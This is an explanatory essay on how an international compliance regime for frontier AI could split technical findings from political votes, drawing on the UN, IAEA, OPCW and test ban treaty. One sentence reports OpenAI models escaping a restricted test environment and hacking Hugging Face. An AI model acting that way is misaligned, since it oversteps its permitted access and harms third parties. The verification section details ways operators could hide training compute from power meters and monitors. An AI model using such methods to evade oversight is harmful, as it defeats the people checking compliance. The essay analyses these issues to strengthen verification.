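# Separating technical findings from political decisions in an AI compliance regime

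## The decisions between a suspected breach and a response

International agreements that restrict a dangerous technology usually come with a compliance regime, the rules and institutions through which states check on one another and decide how to respond to a breach. Most such regimes have a monitoring body of experts, which collects and assesses the evidence, and a council of governments, which takes the political decisions. Nuclear material and chemical weapons have had such regimes for decades. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, has none, although leaders on several continents called for steps towards one during the autumn of 2026. Anyone who drafts one will have to settle what the experts may do on their own authority and when governments start to vote.

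Handling a suspected breach involves six decisions: whether to investigate, what the facts are, whether to declare a breach, who is responsible, whether to publish, and how to respond. Suppose states have agreed that operators must register any AI training run above 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of the calculations performed) before it starts. Electricity records and satellite images suggest that a data centre with 50,000 advanced chips has been working on something large for 100 days, but nobody has registered a run there.

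### Six decisions about one data centre

Someone first has to decide whether the electricity records justify an investigation, which could mean a demand for computer logs or a visit by inspectors. A visit could expose a company's trade secrets or a ministry's military secrets. The head of the monitoring body might make the decision to investigate alone, a rival government might have the right to force it, or the council might have to vote. If the suspected state can block the investigation, the other five decisions may never arise.

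The investigators then have to make a finding of fact, a statement of what happened. Each of the data centre's 50,000 chips can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, together they could have performed at most 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than four times the limit. But chips in a training run do not sustain their top speed. At an average of 40 per cent of it, these would have performed 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, well over the limit, but at 20 per cent they would have performed about 0.9 × 10²⁶, which is legal. Or the chips may have trained several smaller models, or spent half their time answering customers' queries. Somebody also has to set the standard of proof, which is how sure the investigators must be before they write "above the limit".

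A determination of non-compliance formally states that the facts amount to a violation of what a state promised. Making one requires interpreting the agreement as well as the logs. For example, the company may have hidden the run from a government that had done everything the agreement required. Even when the facts are public, their legal status can be unclear. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays from the New York Times that the event's status under the EU's AI Act was unclear because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release.

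Attribution, a statement of who was responsible for an act, can be the hardest of the six. The owner of the data centre may rent its chips to customers abroad, and the customer on the contract may be a shell company. Inspectors could prove from the logs that the run took place and still not know whether the owner, a foreign laboratory or the host country's defence ministry was responsible, and each answer would implicate a different government.

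The monitoring body could release its findings to the accused state alone, to the council, to every party to the agreement, or to the public. A full public report on the data centre would reveal how many chips it holds and who rents them, and would show future violators how the body detects hidden runs. Someone therefore also has to decide what to cut, and whoever does so has considerable power over the finding.

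The last step is the response by governments to the breach. They might ask the host state to halt the run and delete the resulting model, stop selling chips to that state, or impose wider sanctions.

Real cases do not keep to this order. Agreements bind states, so a council may refuse to declare a breach until it knows whether a state was behind the act. A state that bars the inspectors may face a response before anyone has established any facts about its data centre. Publication can come at any stage, including through a leak.

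### Three organisations and their voting rules

Most of what anyone knows about sharing these decisions between experts and governments comes from three organisations.

The United Nations Security Council is the UN organ responsible for international peace and security. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and its decisions bind every UN member. It is a political body with no standing inspectorate for its sanctions, and it has relied largely on panels of experts, small groups of specialists who report to it, for evidence of who keeps or breaks them.

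The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear power and runs safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors belong to the secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, under a director-general. The council in this case is the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can declare a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, but can impose only mild penalties itself, such as suspending technical help.

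The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. It has a secretariat with inspectors and a director-general, while governments sit on a 41-state Executive Council and in a yearly conference of all the parties. Since 2018 the OPCW has also had a mandate to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, a task few international inspectorates have had.

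These bodies vote by different rules, and the rule often decides the outcome. Suppose a council of fifteen votes on whether the data centre's run was a breach, and every member except the suspected state votes in favour. By majority vote, the declaration passes. Under consensus, a decision passes only if no member objects, so the suspected state can block the declaration alone. A member that stays silent does not block it. Under a veto, the result depends on which state is accused. A substantive decision of the Security Council needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member, so the declaration would pass if the suspected state were an elected member and fail if it were a permanent one.

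The majority needed for a decision also differs between bodies. The IAEA's Board decides most questions by a simple majority of members present and voting, and abstentions are not counted. The OPCW's Executive Council needs two-thirds of all its members on matters of substance, which is 28 votes out of 41, so fourteen states can block a decision by abstaining. The World Trade Organization uses negative consensus for the rulings of its trade-dispute panels, meaning that a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winning side, agrees to stop it. A single objection is therefore enough for the ruling to take effect, whereas under ordinary consensus it would block the ruling.

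### Where voting should begin

There is little dispute about who should make the first and last of the six decisions. Few people want ambassadors to estimate chip speeds, and few want inspectors to impose an embargo, since governments have to pay for it and carry it out. The disagreement is about where in the middle, as a measurement turns into an accusation, expert authority should end and voting begin. If voting begins too early, a government under suspicion can trade favours to prevent an unwelcome finding. If it begins too late, unelected officials can set off a confrontation between nuclear powers based on an estimate that might be 40 per cent or might be 20.

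Opinion divides most clearly over publication, for which there are three options. Under automatic publication, a fixed rule sets the release date and nobody can block an individual report. The report on the data centre would appear, say, thirty days after the council received it. Under expert authority, the head of the monitoring body decides whether and when to publish. This leaves room to protect a source or let a quiet settlement proceed, but it also exposes one official to pressure from all sides. Under government consent, the council must agree before a report is published. If the council works by consensus, the accused state or a single ally can block the report.

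A more sceptical view is that technical findings can't be cleanly separated from political decisions, so it matters less where a treaty draws the line. The data centre case gives this view some support, because experts chose which building to look at, what counts as one run, and how much doubt to tolerate, and governments appointed and fund those experts.

People who work close to the line between technical findings and political decisions act as though it is worth defending. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts assess the science but do not carry out inspections, presented its first report in July 2026. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's work of supplying evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner,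 Kerry and colleagues, 2026). If policy advice can politicise a panel's work, accusing a named state of a breach is far more likely to do so.

### The calls of autumn 2026

No binding international regime for frontier AI exists. The EU's AI Act binds developers who sell in the EU. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order also rules out mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues note. In September, President Trump gathered leading executives to sign an agreement that rests mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

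On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

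That last phrase leaves a gap in the middle of the six decisions. Verification covers the investigation and the facts, and a response would begin at a meeting of states. Between the two, somebody must announce that a threshold has been crossed, and the signatories do not say whether this would be done by an expert or by a vote.

Twenty-two people from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and ministers from Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. More importantly, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). France was listed as a signatory two days later. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel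 Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish-language report, counted 26 countries by 25 September, still without the United States or China.

A monitoring body would most need to inspect the United States and China. The UN panel's report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, puts about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. The US government opposes international regulation because it says this would slow innovation, and Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised to keep seeking an agreement, Uuk reports. China has been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July.

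António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had argued before the Norwegian and Finnish launch that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated and nobody could verify them, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant, among other things, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. His term ends in December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety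 Framework* (2026), so he will leave office before that deadline.

The summit also called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, Xinhua reports. In the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, Tanner and colleagues report. A council of governments may well put capacity-building first too.

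Britain, which had stayed off the September list, set out its own plan on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Those experts would check companies, whereas inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW check whether states have kept their promises. An AI regime would probably have to do both, because private firms carry out most of the large training runs but only governments can sign the treaty.

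Burnham is aiming for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he conceded that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The G20 includes the two big absentees, the United States and China, but it customarily works by consensus, so either could block the compact before it contains a monitoring body.

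## Who can start an investigation, and who can end it

Experts rarely have the power to open an investigation themselves. In October 2025 the OPCW's director-general told its Executive Council that allegations of chemical weapons use were growing around the world, but that his secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" and has to wait for a request (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). The OPCW is permanent, but the UN's panels of experts on sanctions need governments' agreement to continue, and in 2024 a single veto closed one of the best known.

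### How governments set up a sanctions panel

When the Security Council imposes sanctions on a country, it usually creates a committee to administer them. All fifteen Council members sit on the committee, and it decides by consensus. Diplomats call the North Korea committee the 1718 Committee, after the resolution that imposed sanctions following the country's first nuclear test in 2006. The committee had no investigators until 2009, when a second test led the Council to add a panel of experts. The panel's mandate came from paragraph 26 of resolution 1874, which the Council later adjusted in resolution 2094, as TASS's *Russia vetoes extension of mandate of UN experts on sanctions against DPRK* notes. The UN Secretary-General appointed up to seven experts, and later eight, in consultation with the committee, and they worked under its direction.

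Governments could constrain the panel at every stage. The Council had to pass a resolution to create it. Committee members could object to proposed experts. The experts had no right to enter a country without its government's permission, so they relied on information from governments, approved visits, and public material such as shipping data and satellite images. The mandate expired after about a year unless the Council voted to renew it.

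The yearly vote was the strongest of these controls because the panel would close unless the Council extended it. Any permanent member could therefore close the panel on its own by voting against the next extension.

### The veto of March 2024

For 14 years the Security Council renewed the North Korea panel unanimously. In March 2024 the United States proposed another extension, to 30 April 2025. According to Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, members postponed the vote from 22 March to allow more negotiation, but the talks seem to have produced no revised text (*DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal*, 2024). Russia vetoed the resolution on 28 March, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining.

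Russia's representative criticised both the panel and the sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. He called the panel "a weapon" of the West that repeated biased information, analysed newspaper headlines and assessed poor-quality photographs. He described the sanctions as out of date, harmful to ordinary North Koreans and unique in having no end date or provision for adjustment. Russia had asked for a one-year limit on the entire sanctions regime as part of the deal to renew the panel. China's representative also said sanctions should not be indefinite, and asked members to consider a Russian draft instead.

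The United States said Russia cast the veto because the panel had started reporting on Russia's own violations the previous year. Several other members accused Russia of buying North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine. South Korea's representative compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed".

The timing supports the American explanation, since Russia had voted for the panel every year until the panel began to look at Russia. The complaint about open-ended sanctions may still be sincere. A state that regrets agreeing to indefinite sanctions can't remove them while the United States, Britain and France hold vetoes, and the panel's renewal was one of the few things it could threaten to withhold.

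The yearly vote also gave members leverage long before anyone used a veto. Malta's representative said the draft already contained significant compromises, including a confidential midterm report and a promise of wider discussions about the sanctions. The panel's supporters were accepting less public reporting so that the panel could continue.

The mandate expired on 30 April 2024, but the sanctions remained in force, as the Associated Press (2024) reported on the day of the vote. The committee was still amending its sanctions list on 13 November 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). Every state is still legally bound to enforce the sanctions on North Korea, but no UN experts check whether it does.

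The outcome depended on what would happen if the Council did not agree on a new resolution. If the Council had created a panel that lasted until members voted to close it, Russia would have needed nine votes and the consent of the United States, Britain and France to end it. With members holding the same positions, Russia would have had one vote, or two if China had joined it, and the panel would have continued. Russia had used its veto in the same way in 2017 to end a joint UN–OPCW investigation of chemical attacks in Syria.

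The effect of the panel's absence on North Korea's behaviour is harder to judge. The Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights, a campaign group in Seoul, reported in June 2026 that the country's banned coal and mineral exports had rebounded without UN oversight, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). But the group also traced the trade through China and Russia, and both governments could have relaxed their enforcement even if the panel had remained.

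### The team that eleven states set up instead

After the veto, the United States announced that it would look for another way to investigate (Davenport, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, 2024). In October 2024, eleven countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT): the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea (Security Council Report, *August 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026).

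The team had published three reports by September 2026. The first covered North Korea's military dealings with Russia, the subject that had probably led to the end of the UN panel's mandate. It found that North Korea had sent arms and troops and received fuel and weapons in return, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. The second, in October 2025, covered hacking and North Korean IT workers abroad. It put North Korea's thefts between January and September 2025 at $1.65 billion or more, including $1.4 billion from one raid on the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, as Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* reports. Analysts at 38 North, a publication that specialises in North Korea, considered the report one of the most comprehensive accounts of the country's cyber operations in *Assessing the MSMT’s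 DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025).

The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are working in at least 17 countries and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. It places 20,000 to 70,000 of them in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia.

A UN panel would have struggled to publish much of this, because China and Russia sat on the committee that supervised it. The team does not need an annual vote to continue, and none of its members has an interest in protecting North Korea. It chooses its subjects and publishes when its members are ready. It has also kept some practices of a fair investigation. It notified 35 countries before releasing the labour report and printed replies that contained substantive new information, a test that a simple denial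 would not have met.

The team's weaknesses come from its membership. Its members are the United States and ten allies or close partners, and its evidence is limited to what they supply and what is publicly available. The MSMT concedes that it can't independently verify everything it takes from the media. Its upper estimate for workers is almost three times the lower one. Nobody from a neutral country, or from China or Russia, has approved the figures, so readers in those countries have to decide whether to trust the eleven governments.

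North Korea has exploited this. Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* reports that in January 2026 North Korea called the team's work "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN. After the labour report, it called the team a US-backed "ghost group", according to *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (Hou, 2026). North Korea rejects the sanctions altogether, so its opinion of the team reveals little. The team's lack of authority over other governments matters more. The Security Council had urged all UN members to cooperate with its panel, but a government can ignore a letter from the MSMT without defying the UN.

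The team also combines steps that the UN system at least kept separate. In October 2026 its eleven members and the EU issued a statement that highlighted the team's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyber operations and overseas workers, as Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports. The governments that collect the evidence also decide what it proves, publish it and impose penalties. This is quick, but it makes it easy for the accused to say that the governments decided on guilt before they looked at the evidence.

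### The Iran panel that did not come back

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal tested whether a voting rule could get around a veto. Under its "snapback" provision, if one of the parties complained of a serious breach, the Security Council's suspended sanctions on Iran would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback in August 2025, and by their account the sanctions came back into force in late September, along with the Iran committee and its panel of experts.

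The panel has existed only on paper. China and Russia argue that the three European countries had no right to trigger the snapback and that all UN sanctions ended on 18 October 2025, so there is no committee for a panel to assist. In April 2026 they rejected the UN Secretariat's proposed candidates for the panel, and by June it was still not operating, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Russia also objected to the Council holding its 9 June meeting on the subject, according to the machine transcript in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) sets out the legal case on each side and concludes that two permanent members can cripple sanctions in practice even if they are legally in force.

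The outcome depended on the voting rule. In March the United States held the Council's rotating presidency and tried to restart the committee's regular briefings. Russia forced a vote on the agenda. No state has a veto on procedural questions, and Russia lost by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions. But the committee has to agree on its reports by consensus, so the same two objections blocked the report that the United States wanted to present. The snapback made the return of sanctions automatic, but a body in which any member can block a decision still had to appoint the people who would monitor them.

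Because members could not agree on whether the Iran committee exists, they also could not agree on who should chair the Council's other committees in 2026. The North Korea committee, which had already lost its panel, still had no chair in August.

### Two rules for sending inspectors

Treaties with their own inspectorates usually avoid vetoes, but governments still decide whether some inspections take place. Two treaties from the 1990s have opposite rules for making that decision.

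Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to any site on another party's territory. The director-general checks that the request is in order and begins preparations. The 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it can do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Stopping it takes three quarters of all members, or 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if at least eleven members support it, abstain or miss the meeting.

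Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. If both are on the Executive Council, 39 members remain. Opponents would still need 31 votes to stop the inspection if "all its members" means all 41, so nine states would be enough to let it go ahead.

The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, has the reverse default. A party that suspects a secret test can request an on-site inspection, using data from the treaty's monitoring stations or its own technical intelligence. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council then has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members must vote in favour. Twenty-two members can therefore block the inspection just by abstaining, because only 29 votes remain. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, neither votes, and 20 abstentions among the other 49 members are enough.

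Suppose a council of 51 states voted on whether to inspect the suspicious data centre, with 29 in favour, two against and 20 abstaining. The inspection would not go ahead under the test ban rule. It would go ahead under the chemical weapons rule, because blocking it would take 39 votes. A government that depends on the accused state for trade or weapons, but does not want to defend it in public, is likely to abstain. Its abstention would in effect count for the inspection under the chemical weapons rule and against it under the test ban rule.

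Once a test ban inspection is under way, the default changes to letting it continue. The team sends a progress report within 25 days of approval, and the inspection goes on unless a majority of all members, 26 states, votes to end it. Drilling for radioactive samples needs 26 votes in favour, as does any extension beyond the initial 60 days. If the inspectors recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless two thirds of members, 34 states, vote to continue it. The negotiators set the default separately for each step, and made it hardest to start an inspection or make it more intrusive.

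Nobody has used either rule. The test ban treaty has not entered into force, because several of the 44 states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. The chemical weapons rule has been in force since 1997, but no party had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

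States have suspected violations without requesting an inspection. An early study by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies found that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention but had not requested one. In April 2018 a US-led coalition bombed Syria over chemical attacks. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead. In a current case, the Washington Post has reported that Sudan's authorities secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons, and some parties have asked Sudan for an explanation under Article IX. The OPCW has offered Sudan technical help with an investigation, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

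Requesting a challenge inspection is unattractive because a state must make the accusation in its own name and supply the information behind it, which may expose its intelligence sources. The accused state can demand an inspection in return, and if the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the evidence is gone, it can claim to have been cleared. Parties also have the easier option of asking the secretariat for an improvised mission. They have requested missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Britain and Ukraine, often at the invitation of the country where the chemicals turned up.

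The OPCW also carries out routine inspections of declared sites, which nobody has to request and which imply no accusation. It reported that it had planned 200 visits to chemical plants in 2025 and had completed 154 of them, in 37 countries, by early October. These inspections would not find a secret weapons plant that a state never declared. Still, the contrast between 200 routine inspections a year and no challenge inspections in 28 years suggests that the need for an accuser has held back challenge inspections far more than the voting rule has.

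Inspectors need practical help from governments even when they have a right to inspect. The Convention requires states to give OPCW inspectors visas valid for at least two years, but according to the OPCW, by May 2025 only 144 of the 193 parties had issued or promised these visas or did not require them. Fifty-one had not named the airport or border post where a team could enter. These gaps may be due to neglect, but they could delay an inspection that the Executive Council has only 12 hours to block.

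### Permanence, money and the default

The first lesson for an AI monitoring body is to avoid a mandate that lapses unless governments renew it. A body founded by treaty, like the OPCW's secretariat, continues until the parties change the treaty. One based on a Security Council resolution or a G20 communiqué would be much easier to end. Since the United States and China have most of the world's large AI data centres, the body would soon have to investigate one of them or a close partner. If its mandate needed renewing, it would be most at risk of being shut down at the next renewal.

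Still, requiring renewal forces a body that has become careless or biased to answer for its work, and governments may accept inspectors more readily if they know the arrangement can end. Drafters could address both concerns with a review every five years, after which the body would continue unless, say, two thirds of the parties voted to close it. They could also make the monitors' mandate last as long as the rules they monitor, so that no state could keep the rules on paper while removing the means of checking them. Russia sought such a link in 2024, but to put an end date on the sanctions.

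A permanent body can still run out of money and have to pause its work without anyone voting to stop it. In November 2026 the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that it was missing about €21 million of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues. The organisation may have to pause its work on destroying chemical weapons in Syria, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

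The usual penalty for not paying contributions is weak. Under the test ban treaty, a state loses its vote only once it owes two full years of contributions, according to the text published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force. A government that wanted less inspection might accept that penalty. The treaty divides costs according to the UN's scale, on which the United States and China pay the most, so an AI body funded in the same way would depend on the two states it most needed to inspect. It would be safer with a reserve worth a year or two of its budget, or with a fee on each registered training run.

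Drafters also have to choose whether inspections go ahead by default. The chemical weapons rule makes it much harder for a suspected state to escape inspection through its friends' abstentions, but the record since 1997 suggests that this would not be enough, because the states with the best evidence may prefer not to accuse anyone. An AI agreement could instead require an inspection whenever a measurement crossed a fixed threshold, for example when electricity use exceeded what registered activity could explain. The monitoring body could then inspect without an accusation or a vote. However, there would be false alarms, and inspectors would visit laboratories that had done nothing wrong and had trade secrets to protect. Both treaties let the inspected state shield sensitive equipment if it makes every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

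The United States, China and Russia all accepted the stronger rule when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The test ban treaty has a weaker default but still lacks American and Chinese ratification. This probably has more to do with what the treaties ban than with their voting rules, since giving up nuclear tests may be a greater sacrifice for a nuclear power than giving up chemical weapons. The three countries may also have accepted challenge inspections because they expected them to be rare.

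## How measurements become a finding of fact

An inspection or a power meter gives the monitoring body raw data. To reach a finding such as "this site trained a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP", experts have to find the chips, determine what ran on them, convert that into the quantity the agreement limits, estimate how wrong the result might be, and decide whether they are sure enough to report the finding.

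*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible evidence into six layers. Three come from devices: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three come from whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agents. Satellite images supplement these. The layers should fail in different ways, so that an operator who evades one still has to evade the others. The layers that rely on people could start soon, but a determined state could probably get around the devices until researchers have done much more work on them.

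### Finding the chips

A register of chips is a natural starting point, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to work while production stays concentrated. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that owned them, but it located the buildings for only about 15 per cent. A register of owners also doesn't show what a chip is doing.

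Satellites can find large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, draws around 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or a hotel, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt threshold rests on one analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a state that tried to hide a site with 10,000 chips or more might succeed.

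Satellites could miss violations of a strict limit on training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would reach that limit in 29 days, at a site a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably find.

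Electricity records are also ambiguous. A power company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power in the same way. The records can justify an inspection, which requires little technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

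Inspectors could check a sample of chips rather than every one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) calculates sample sizes for a world with 2.5 billion usable chips. If a serious breach took 100,000 of them for a year, inspectors would need to check about 58,000 chips to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. If it took only 10,000, they would need to check 580,000. For comparison, the paper puts the IAEA's workload at roughly 140,000 items a year. These sample sizes are valid only if an inspector who examines a chip can tell what it has been doing.

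### Working out what ran

Electricity consumption seems to be a direct measure of computation, because every operation uses energy. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), a monitoring body should be able to make a reasonable estimate of a data centre's FLOP from the energy it receives.

Later measurements make this look too hopeful. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the energy used by one operation on an Nvidia A100 chip varied about 25-fold, mainly with the number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number). A meter therefore can't distinguish a few high-energy operations from many low-energy ones. An operator could use low-energy operations for its declared work, let the inspectors assume the work used more energy, and use the difference for hidden work. In the worst case, the power record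 could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's declared capacity, a figure that can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster format. The researchers also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent. When they assumed that inspectors could re-run the declared work under the observed conditions, and added every other restriction they considered, the figure fell to about 6 per cent.

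If the result from a single chip also applied to the data centre with 50,000 chips, the operator could hide about 6 per cent of the site's possible computation. That is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ of 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations, or 25 times a limit of 10²⁴.

Meters are better at detecting whether training is happening at all. During training, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results and compute again, about once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls with them. Answering users' queries produces no such steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this rhythm that caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training while raising false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute observations. An operator could blur the rhythm by varying the work in each cycle. The best disguise hid up to 73 per cent of observations,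 but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent of runs. In small trials, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. The power data came from a simulation, and other machinery with a similar cycle can set off the detector.

A sensor clamped to a chip's own power cable gives more detail. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used one to separate training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models his classifier had not seen. Such classifiers do worse when operators disguise training in ways the designers did not anticipate. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore recorded how a chip behaves during permitted work and flagged anything different. His monitor caught all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among ordinary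 queries, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is weak evidence for a rate, but at that rate 50,000 chips would raise about 5,700 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting.

This method also depends on honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that when he left a permitted activity out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, so inspectors would know that something was wrong. When he slipped some training into the recording, the monitor missed hidden training. Adding 18 training samples to 340 legitimate ones was enough to make it miss one kind of disguised run. A finding that the monitor detected nothing is therefore only as reliable as the inspectors' control over the initial recording.

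Computer logs can show what kind of run took place, how long it lasted and which model it produced, but the operator keeps them and could rewrite them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier record the time and a hash of all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the hashes, which makes it hard to give a false account. Inspectors can also repeat a sample of the declared work to check that the result is the same, although both sides would have to trust the computers used for this. Both checks cover only data centres that the inspectors know about.

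### What staff and spies know

Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a breach. Researchers would notice a false declaration about their own model. Builders, chip suppliers and finance staff would also know about a secret data centre.

A state could watch its engineers' phones and computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies to send relevant staff on regular visits to an office that the monitoring body has secured. Because the visits would be routine, they would not identify anyone as an informer. Financial rewards could encourage false allegations as well as true ones, so they suggest paying only after someone has confirmed the allegation independently. The whole approach may fail if a government picks loyal people and tells each of them very little.

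Intelligence agencies can collect evidence without the suspected state's consent, but they choose what to share and may refuse to explain how they got it, so outsiders have little means of checking it. A monitoring body can safely use a tip or an intercepted message to choose which building to inspect. But if it included either in a published finding without confirming it, the accused state could reasonably object.

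### Facts to count and facts to judge

Some findings require almost no judgment. Scher and colleagues propose a ban on keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If inspectors open a warehouse and find 400 H100s that are not on the register, they only have to count the chips and read the serial numbers. Inspectors from rival countries would get the same answer.

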